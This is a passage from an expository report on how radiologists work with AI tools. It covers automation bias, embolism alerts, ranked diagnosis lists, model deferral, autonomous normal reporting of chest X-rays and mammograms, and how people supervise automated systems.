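| Agreement with experts | Novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| | More experienced | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per X-ray | Novices | 114 | 51 | 31 |
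| | More experienced | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| Seconds of gaze resting on the X-ray | Novices | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| | More experienced | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The model alone scored 0.81, so the readers' changes made its reports worse on average. Khoobi and colleagues had told the readers that the model was a work in progress, and six of the eight reported low trust in it. Even so, novices looked at the X-ray for only about half as long with the prefilled template as with the ordinary one, although with four novices that difference could be due to chance.

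Most of the time saved came from the template. A free-text report took 88 seconds on average. The template cut that by 51 seconds, and the model's answers cut it by another 12. All the readers used the three methods in the same order on the same X-rays, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

### Alerts for lung clots over five years

A radiologist may work with the same tool for years, longer than the hours or weeks that experiments last. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied a hospital system that introduced AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022 to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The tool gives a yes-or-no answer for each CT scan. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the key image. A radiologist still reads every scan.

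The researchers had records of 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, but these include years before the tool arrived. About 62,900 of the scans and 187 of the radiologists belong to the period with AI. In that period, the radiologist and the tool gave the same answer 96.7% of the time:

| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI found a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI found no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

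Radiologists rejected about one in six of the tool's positive results but only about one in 56 of its negative ones. The rejection rate for positive results fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, then roughly levelled off.

Radiologists may have come to trust the tool because later cases showed them that its positive results were usually right. If so, some of their early rejections were missed clots, and the fall in rejections was good for patients.

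Radiologists may have become complacent and stopped checking the alerts carefully. They may also have worried about liability, since a radiologist who wrongly rejects an alert leaves a record of having ignored a warning. In either case, some patients would have got blood thinners, which can cause bleeding, for clots they didn't have.

The developer improved the interface during the study and connected it more closely to the image viewer. A radiologist who can quickly see what the tool has found may accept more correct alerts without becoming less careful. Fewer false alarms would also reduce rejections, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the tool's core function stayed the same.

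The rate of diagnosis gives a partial test. The tool found a clot in 10.7% of scans, so a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% should have added about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else had changed:

10.7% × (30% − 12%) ≈ 1.9%

Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the tool was introduced and 10.3% afterwards, with no visible trend. But the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, so a rise of that size could have gone unnoticed. More accurate alerts would explain a flat rate. So would a change in the patients, and the share of scans from emergency departments did rise from 56% to 75%. Mortality also stayed about the same, which is evidence against a large harm but can't rule out a small one.

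Repeat scans don't settle the question either. The percentages in the study imply that only 26 patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the tool's positive result. On the second scan, the radiologist and the tool both found a clot in eight of these patients, and neither found one in 17. The eight clots could have been there from the start or formed later. A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first was clear, because clots can disappear with treatment. Even when the radiologist and the tool had both found a clot the first time, they both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. It would be a stronger test to have experts reread a sample of accepted and rejected alerts from each year without seeing the tool's results.

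#### Differences between radiologists

The overall rate also combines radiologists with very different habits. The median radiologist rejected about 20% of positive results at first and none by the fifth year. The zero is weak evidence of blind acceptance, because the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and so would have seen roughly seven positive results a year. Someone who rejects 12% of alerts on average would reject none out of seven about 41% of the time. The rejection rate exceeded by only one radiologist in 20 fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose to about 50%.

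The tool's developer also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Radiologists who inspected about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the positive results. Those who inspected 8% of alerts and those who inspected 45% each accepted 81%. Radiologists who ignore the tool can therefore have the same acceptance rate as those who check it closely.

Years of experience had no clear effect on how often radiologists accepted alerts in the hospital data, but in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. Both findings can be true because the hospital data don't show which alerts were wrong. Experienced radiologists could have rejected as many alerts as novices but been better at picking out the wrong ones.

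### Ranked lists

Studies of lists in imaging have mostly dealt with diagnosis, especially from brain MRI. Readers usually name up to three diagnoses, and researchers count the answer as correct if one of them is right.

In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, Kim, Wihl and colleagues (2025) gave six radiology residents 40 difficult cases to diagnose, half using ordinary internet search and half using a search engine that used GPT-4. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports a 2026 study in which Schramm and colleagues showed 12 readers suggestions that GPT-4.1 had made from the readers' own descriptions of the images. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, by Song, Baek and colleagues (2026), five readers diagnosed 127 brain tumours and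 could then revise their answers after seeing three diagnoses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an older study, *The virtual reference radiologist*, Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues let six residents question GPT-4 freely about 40 scans of various kinds.

| Study | Readers | Right diagnosis in top three, without model | With model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Radiology residents | 46.5% | 61.4% |
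| Schramm and colleagues | Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| | Radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| | Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% |
| Song and colleagues | Trainee radiologists | 62.5% | 81.1% |
| | Neuroradiologists | 80.7% | 90.2% |
| Siepmann and colleagues | Radiology residents | 75.4% | 78.3% |

The least experienced readers gained the most. Two of the smaller gains could be due to chance. One was for neuroradiologists in Schramm and colleagues' study, and the other was in Siepmann and colleagues' study, where the residents still became significantly more confident.

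Top-three accuracy may overstate how useful lists are, because a reader can improve it by copying an entry without believing it. In Song and colleagues' study, the specialists' top-three accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points, but their first-choice accuracy rose only from 69.3% to 71.3%, which could be due to chance. The trainees' first-choice accuracy rose from 48.0% to 58.8%. Only the first choice matters when selecting a protocol, because the patient gets one scan.

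Some of the improvement in that study may also have come from an expert rather than the model. Claude worked from a neuroradiologist's structured description, while the readers had only selected images and the patient's age and sex, so the list could reflect details that the expert had noticed. The readers were also looking at each case for the second time, and there was no comparison group that looked again without a list.

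#### Whether readers picked the right entry

Kim and colleagues recorded what happened in 113 cases:

| | Reader named the right diagnosis | Reader did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model listed it | 60 | 13 |
| Model did not list it | 10 | 30 |

The model listed the right diagnosis in 65% of cases. When it did, the readers included it in their own three diagnoses 82% of the time. They chose from an average of 7.6 suggestions per case, so a shorter list might have made the right one easier to spot. Specialists can pass over a correct suggestion too. In one of Schramm and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 identified the right tumour from a neuroradiologist's description, but the neuroradiologist did not benefit from the suggestion.

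When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the readers found it only 25% of the time, but the cases the model got wrong were probably harder for people as well, so this figure doesn't show that the list misled them. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, an experiment that involved neither AI nor imaging, separates the two explanations better. Participants asked for alternative diagnoses without a checklist included the right one 69% of the time. The figure was 89% with a checklist that contained the right diagnosis and 66% with one that left it out. The incomplete checklist did little or no harm to the range of diagnoses they considered, at least in that experiment.

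#### Order, time and training

When a clinician sees the list may affect how they use it. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians wrote their own diagnoses before using a language model called AMIE. The researchers found in interviews that clinicians tended to stick to their first list. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, doctors who had an AI list while reading a written case gave more of the AI's diagnoses than doctors without one. Asking clinicians for their own diagnoses first may therefore protect them from bad suggestions but also lead them to ignore some good ones. Neither study directly compared showing the list first with showing it later, and none of the imaging studies tested whether readers favour an entry because it is at the top.

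The lists did not save time. The residents in Kim and colleagues' study took an average of 7.4 minutes per case with the model and 7.2 with ordinary search. But they had to type in a description and read the reply, whereas a protocol list can appear as soon as the radiologist opens the order.

Because the models needed a description, they also helped less for those who needed help most. Across the three language models in Schramm and colleagues' study, accuracy was 79% to 84% with the neuroradiologists' descriptions but 63% to 67% with those of the neurology and neurosurgery residents. Training can help. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiology residents a ten-minute lesson on describing a finding and writing an instruction. The residents had the right diagnosis in their top three in 32% of cases with ordinary search, 45% with a language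 model before the lesson and 63% after it. They used the three methods in that order, so practice may account for part of the gain. A protocol model avoids this problem by reading the order directly, but it depends on the ordering doctor's description.

#### A list against a single answer

Spitzer and colleagues' randomised experiment is the most direct comparison of the two formats, and neither a list of five diagnoses nor a single diagnosis clearly improved accuracy. But the formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right. Its single answer was correct in 15 of the 20 cases. Its list included the right diagnosis in 16 cases but ranked it first in only 13.

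Radiologists were most accurate with a third format, which gave one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes, but GPT-4 was also right more often in this format (80%) than when it gave a single answer without reasoning. The results for physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study show the risk of presenting persuasive evidence for a wrong answer. A fairer test would vary only how the same model output is presented.

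None of these studies involved choosing a protocol, and none used only the cases that a model had deferred. The evidence for protocol lists is therefore mainly that they usually contain the right answer. How much this leaves open is clear from the earlier calculation for 1,000 orders, in which 285.2 lists contained the recorded protocol and 24.8 did not. If radiologists overlooked 18% of the correct entries and found 25% of the missing ones, as Kim and colleagues' residents did, the lists would lead to about 70 errors:

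285.2 × 0.178 + 24.8 × 0.75 ≈ 69

The earlier example assumed wrong choices on 5% of good lists and gave 39. Radiologists choosing among three familiar protocols may do much better than residents faced with rare brain diseases, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

The best way to display a list is also uncertain. In an interview with RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. The studies of lists described here did not test this.

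### When the model withholds its answer

When a model defers, the clinician is supposed to be in the same position as if there were no AI. Simulations of learned routing rely on this assumption because they reuse decisions that clinicians made without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

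The patients had acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of them, and each has its own treatment (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, respectively), so every case required three decisions. The AI gave each cause a score from 0 to 100.

The experiment drew on 45 real patients and worked as follows:

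- Each clinician treated three patients without AI.
- The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to a version that withheld some of them.
- Both groups treated six more patients. For three of these, at least one prediction was on the list to be withheld.
- In place of a withheld prediction, clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you". They had already confirmed that this meant the model might or might not believe that the patient had the condition.

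The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of the few correct ones chosen for withholding.

| Measure | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unnecessary treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered less than half of the loss. Accuracy remained seven points lower than without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left about 11 more untreated than they had without AI, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and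 colleagues point out that, for these patients, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, despite the explanation beforehand. This would resemble the Nottingham readers' response to mammograms without marks. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If the AI shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, a clinician may settle on heart failure and forget that the patient could have both.

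The effect seemed to depend on whether clinicians had used a decision-support tool in practice. The false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without AI among clinicians who had never used one, and two points higher among those who had. This difference only weakly suggests that training might help, because the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI).

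These results may not apply to radiology, because the participants were not radiologists and were choosing treatments in an online survey rather than reading images or assigning protocols. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with the cases that used AI.

The method of withholding was also unrealistically accurate. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those withheld. A real system has only a confidence score, so it would show clinicians some wrong predictions and withhold many more correct ones.

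However, the model withheld only part of its output for each patient. A protocol system that defers an order normally withholds its one automatic choice and offers either a list or nothing. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either the AI's whole answer or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. People may find it easier to interpret the absence of any answer than a gap among other answers.

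A department planning to defer cases should therefore measure clinicians' error rate, which is r in the cost rule for automation, with the deferral message on the screen. For the decisions in this experiment, the rate was 45% with the message, while records from before the AI would have shown 38%.

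## AI that reports normal images without a radiologist

An autonomous reporting system has to recognise only clearly normal images. The model gives each image an abnormality score. If the score is below a low threshold, the system issues a normal report and no radiologist reads the image. A radiologist reads every other image as usual.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. According to Oxipit, the software sends these reports directly to the hospital's information system and removes the X-rays from the radiologists' worklist. It leaves an X-ray on the list when it detects an abnormality or can't rule out a very small one.

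When the AI reports images without a radiologist, its only possible error is to report an abnormal image as normal. Sending a normal image to a radiologist saves no work but does no harm. Developers therefore choose a threshold that catches nearly every abnormal image, even though many normal images will still need a radiologist.

### Why a ranked list adds little

A radiologist would learn nothing from a list of the two possible answers, and very little from "not clearly normal" alone. In a Danish study of ChestLink, 78% of the X-rays the software left for a radiologist were abnormal, compared with 72% of all the X-rays.

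A list of findings would be more useful, and some models already produce one. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* describes Annalise Enterprise CXR, which looks for up to 124 findings, 39 of them harmless. To adapt it for reporting normal X-rays, the company rescaled the scores for the other 85 findings and used the highest as the score for the whole image, so an X-ray counts as normal only if its top-ranked finding has a low score. A hospital could use the same ranking both to report the lowest-scoring X-rays automatically and to list likely findings for the rest.

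### Chest X-rays

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on past X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in and around Copenhagen. To set the correct answers, two chest radiologists labelled each X-ray and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the software's results (RSNA, *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays*, 2023).

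| Radiologists' label | X-rays | ChestLink reports as normal | ChestLink leaves for a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 429 | 120 | 309 |
| Abnormal, critical | 617 | 1 | 616 |
| Abnormal, not critical | 483 | 9 | 474 |
| All | 1,529 | 130 | 1,399 |

ChestLink's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100). It correctly reported 120 X-rays as normal, which is 7.8% of all the X-rays. But 10 of its 130 normal reports (7.7%) were wrong. The sensitivity looks much better than this error rate because the same ten mistakes are only 0.9% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays.

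Nine of the ten mistakes involved findings that the radiologists had classed as unremarkable, such as an extra rib in the neck or slight wear in the spine. In the tenth, the AI missed a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. The hospital's radiologist had also reported that X-ray as normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the disease. One serious miss in 130 reports is a rate of 0.8%, but with so few reports the true rate could plausibly be about 4%.

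The reference radiologists judged only what was visible on the X-ray, so a disease that didn't show on it would not count as a miss. That is a reasonable test of whether software can replace a radiologist's reading, since one could not have seen the disease either, but it does not measure how many patients with a normal report are healthy.

The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of only 72.3%, which led to headlines about AI outperforming radiologists. The researchers reject the comparison, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. ChestLink reached its high sensitivity by leaving 91% of all X-rays for someone else to read, and a program that left every X-ray to someone else would have had a sensitivity of 100%. Radiologists also have to clear normal X-rays, and they cleared 91.8% of them, while ChestLink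 cleared 28%. Of the 299 abnormal X-rays that the reports called normal, 190 had only unremarkable findings, which these hospitals do not routinely report.

The amount of work saved depends on how many patients are normal as well as on the software:

share of X-rays correctly reported = share that are normal × specificity = 28% × 28% ≈ 7.8%

*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* cites a study from primary care in which 46% to 48% of the X-rays were normal. With the same specificity, ChestLink would have correctly reported about 13% of them. Autonomous reporting is therefore better suited to a clinic that takes referrals from family doctors than to a hospital ward.

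#### Setting the threshold

The same Danish group then tested the Annalise software at several thresholds in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). This time they counted an X-ray with only harmless findings as normal. Of 1,961 patients, 730 had normal X-rays and 1,231 had abnormal X-rays. The numbers of misses in the table are calculated from the sensitivities.

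| Sensitivity | Correct normal reports | Abnormal X-rays reported as normal | Share of normal reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | under 1% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 6% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% adds 165 correct reports and about 11 misses. Lowering it further to 98.0% adds only 41 more correct reports and another dozen misses. One of those dozen was a tumour in a 67-year-old woman that looked like a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) shows her X-ray. The radiologist had reported the finding and referred her for a CT scan. The software would have reported the X-ray as normal at the 98.0% setting but left it for the radiologist at 99.0%.

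The researchers also asked whether software and radiologists make equally serious mistakes. They lowered the software's sensitivity to 87.2% to match the hospitals' reports, so that each missed 158 abnormal X-rays. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which were the software's.

| Seriousness of the miss | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
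| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

At the radiologists' level of sensitivity, the software made nearly twice as many critical misses as they did, a difference too large to be due to chance. Patients would be worse off if a hospital let it report X-rays at that level. Plesner suggests that radiologists do better because they interpret an image in light of the patient's symptoms and history. The software made no more critical misses than the radiologists when its sensitivity was at least 95.4%, as it is at all three settings in the earlier table.

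#### Larger studies in Britain

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes how Sonam Vadera and colleagues at University Hospital Birmingham analyzed 82,761 chest X-ray reports. Language software sorted the clinicians' reports into normal and abnormal, and the researchers compared them with the results from ChestLink, the commercial AI. ChestLink would have reported 9,821 X-rays as normal. Its result differed from the clinician's report in 426 of these (4.3%), and the difference was clinically significant in 15 (0.15% of the 9,821).

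The hospital would save less work than these figures suggest, because the software can't process every X-ray. Aditya Kale, who leads the hospital's audits of medical algorithms, gives figures for a full year in an interview on Oxipit's website. Of nearly 200,000 chest X-rays, ChestLink could process 140,000, and it would have reported just under 15,000 as normal. Kale calls this a 10.5% reduction in work, but it is about 7.5% of all the X-rays. He thinks it is too early to let the software send out reports and wants to run it in the background first.

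In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested the Annalise software at five NHS hospital sites for a year. The software analysed 63,083 new X-rays while radiologists read them as usual. It classed 12,422 as normal, and experts who reviewed its disagreements with the radiologists found 31 clinically significant misses. The paper reports a miss rate of 0.05%, which is the share of all X-rays analysed. Among those the software classed as normal, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400.

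*Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) also calculates its error rate as a share of all X-rays, not just those the software classed as normal. It reports a rate of 0.77% for patients referred by family doctors, but the software classed only a fifth of the X-rays as normal, so about 4% of those classifications were wrong. The radiologists who audited the errors judged none of them clinically significant.

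The table puts the results of the four studies that used a fixed setting on the same basis.

| Study | X-rays reported as normal | Normal reports that disagreed with the reference | Normal reports with a serious miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals, ChestLink | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Birmingham, ChestLink | 11.9% | 4.3% | 0.15% |
| Five NHS sites, Annalise | 19.7% | 6% | 0.25% |
| NHS trusts, family doctors' referrals | 20.0% | 4% | none found |

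The researchers defined a serious miss differently, so small differences in the last column mean little. The reference was also weaker in Birmingham and at the five NHS sites than in Denmark, because it was one clinician's report as interpreted by language software. Storey and colleagues had to discard 412 disagreements because that software had misread the report. More importantly, experts reviewed only the disagreements, so an abnormality that both the clinician and the model missed would not be counted, and a normal report for the Danish man with pneumonia would have been counted as correct.

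#### The RSNA debate

At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2025, two radiologists from Philadelphia debated whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. Klenske reported their arguments in the meeting's *Daily Bulletin*.

Warren Gefter argued against letting AI report images without a radiologist. He said that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough and can't reason about an image in context, especially in complex cases. He called fully autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". He would rather have AI draft reports and gather earlier images and clinical information for a radiologist.

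Saurabh Jha argued that doctors now use chest X-rays to manage known disease and check procedures, such as the placement of a feeding tube, rather than to make diagnoses. He thinks this work does not require a medical degree. He also said that checking every result would defeat the purpose of the software, that some radiologists do worse with AI than without it, and that radiologists spend too much time on simple cases.

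In an informal poll by the *Daily Bulletin*, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. RSNA does not give the number of votes, and people who chose to answer may not represent radiologists in general.

The Danish results support Gefter's point about context, since at the same sensitivity the software's misses were more serious than the radiologists'. They also weaken Jha's claim that chest X-rays no longer serve for diagnosis, because one X-ray led to the CT scan of the woman with a tumour. Checking the position of a tube isn't always easy either. In another Danish case, the reporting radiologist and the software at its 98.0% setting both missed that a catheter may have entered the wrong vein.

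Gefter objected to AI that reads every chest X-ray, but ChestLink reports only the clearest normal images and leaves the complex cases to radiologists. That would also partly meet Jha's aim of freeing radiologists from simple work.

Amy Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford whom RSNA also asked for her view, estimated that 15% to 20% of the reports written by generative models contain unsupported statements, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray that doesn't exist. She expected developers to solve this problem soon, but thought that AI was not yet ready to sign reports. Software that can only issue a standard sentence saying that the X-ray is normal cannot invent findings, but it can still miss an abnormality.

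Companies are also developing AI that drafts full reports. In June 2026, the FDA gave Aidoc a "breakthrough" designation for software that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The designation is meant to speed up the FDA's review and does not allow Aidoc to sell the software. If a radiologist checks each draft, the software would provide the kind of support that Gefter proposed.

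### Breast screening

Far more of the reporting could be automated in breast screening, because nearly all the images are normal, but the automation is also harder to evaluate. Suppose 100,000 women have a mammogram and 600 of them have cancer. The AI reports half of the mammograms as normal, including those of six women with cancer. The table compares this result with reporting a random half of the mammograms as normal.

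| Result for the 50,000 mammograms reported as normal | Chosen by AI | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 6 | 300 |
| Negative predictive value | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| Share of all 600 cancers | 1% | 50% |

Only 0.6% of the women have cancer, so software that picked mammograms at random and reported them as normal would be right 99.4% of the time on average. A company could therefore advertise a negative predictive value above 99% for software that does nothing useful. The share of all cancers that the software reports as normal is much more informative. A buyer should ask for that figure and the share of mammograms cleared.

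Radiologists would also have missed some of the six cancers, so automation does not necessarily cause six extra misses. It would also spare some of the other 49,994 women an unnecessary recall for further tests.

#### Vara's certificate

Vara announced its European certificate for "Autonomous Triage" on 2 September 2026, the first for breast screening software of this kind. The certificate puts the software in Class IIb, one of the higher risk classes for medical devices in the EU. At least one radiologist must still read every examination that the software does not class as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that the certificate covers only organised screening, which excludes women who have found a lump.

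The certificate allows screening programmes to use this mode but does not require it. Germany's binding national guideline, for example, calls for two radiologists to read each mammogram. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately. It supplies a monitoring system that can return a site to full reading by radiologists.

#### What PRAIM tested

Vara cites PRAIM, the German study described earlier, as support for its certificate. In that study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software's "normal" tags were not final. Several of the study's researchers work for Vara. The study covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. If a radiologist saw nothing wrong in a mammogram that the software rated among the most suspicious, a "safety net" alert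 prompted them to look again.

Radiologists using Vara's software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and some used it for the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest. The detection rates are corrected for the way these choices formed the groups. Without the correction, they were 6.4 and 6.0.

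Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, so the study tested AI-supported reading, not autonomous reporting. They read the tagged mammograms faster, in a median of 16 seconds instead of 30.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the normal tags had been final. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. The improvement in detection came from other parts of the system rather than from automating the normal results. In the group read with AI, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, while making the normal tags final would have missed 20 cancers. Keeping the safety net and having radiologists read every mammogram would find the most cancers but save the least work.

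Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal. That is 1.6% of all the cancers found, while a random selection of the same size would have contained 56.7%. The true number is probably higher because this count includes only cancers that a radiologist noticed. The study has not yet reported how many women with a normal result developed symptoms before their next screening.

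The tags may also have influenced the radiologists. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the women in the two groups may have differed. But if a normal tag makes radiologists less likely to find a cancer, having them read these mammograms is less of a safeguard than it appears, and full automation would miss fewer additional cancers than expected.

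#### A prospective test of AI-only normal reports

The closest published test of autonomous reporting is AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, by Elías-Cabot and colleagues. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives its design and results. The trial applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 7 or less counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the others with AI support.

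| Measure | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False positives | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with 63.6% fewer readings, but recalls rose by 14.8% in relative terms, above the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that the recall rate met the target, which these figures contradict.

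As in PRAIM, the extra cancers came from AI-supported reading, not from leaving mammograms unread. The standard readers found cancer in 11 of the 19,917 examinations that the software classed as normal. If radiologists had also read those examinations, the total could have been 239 cancers instead of 228. Leaving them unread therefore saved nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer missed.

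These cancers were hard for people to see too. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that ten of the 11 (91%) were noticed by only one of the two standard readers. Both readers noticed the other, which makes 12 correct detections out of a possible 22, so a single radiologist would have found about six of the 11. Automation would therefore add fewer missed cancers in a programme that now uses one reader than in one that uses two.

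Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. Based on the share of each kind of examination that the software cleared, it missed about ten cancers per 10,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and two per 10,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. The software may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, or the standard readers may have found more of the subtle cancers with it, which would reveal more of the software's misses. The trial had too few cases to distinguish between these explanations, but a programme should check the software's performance on each kind of image separately.

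*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, an earlier study of the same approach, found that a higher threshold saved more work but excluded more cancers. Examinations were scored from 1 to 10. Clearing those with scores up to 2 saved 17% of the work and excluded 1% of the cancers that radiologists would have found, while clearing those with scores up to 5 saved 47% and excluded 7%. AITIC cleared a larger share of examinations than either setting, and the 11 missed cancers were 4.4% of all cancers found by the two strategies.

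Two radiologists also read every woman's images in AITIC under the standard strategy, so no woman depended on the software alone. That made the trial safe, but it also meant the trial could not measure what happens after women go home with a normal result from AI alone. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's European certificate nor its United States clearance covers autonomous use.

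#### Cancers that appear between screenings

Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. They then followed the women to count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

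| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The true effect of AI could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is within the researchers' limit of a 20% increase. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

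MASAI did not test autonomous reporting either, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The saving came from removing the second reader for the first group.

A trial like MASAI might also be too small to detect the harm from a good autonomous system. In the example with 100,000 women, six missed cancers would raise the rate of interval cancers from 1.76 to at most 1.82 per 1,000, an increase of about 3%. Detecting that increase reliably would take several million women in each group, and only routine use would provide that many. If the software missed cancers as often as in AITIC, the increase could be about 20%, the limit that MASAI was designed to rule out, so a trial of that size could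 identify such a system.

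## Watching a system after it starts to act

A hospital can keep people in control of a model by having a clinician approve each case before the model's answer takes effect, or by having someone supervise the whole system and step in when it seems to be going wrong. Decision-support mode has case approval built in, while automation mode leaves only supervision.

| | Approving each case | Supervising the system |
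|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The order or image, with the model's suggestion | Totals and trends, perhaps with a sample of cases |
| What the person can stop | That protocol or report | All further automatic decisions, or those at one site or scanner |
| When the person can learn of an error | Before it affects the patient | Days later for a large shift, and sometimes years later for one missed cancer |

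A supervisor might see that the software cleared 52% of yesterday's mammograms, a normal share, without knowing that one of those it cleared showed a tumour.

### How automation removes feedback

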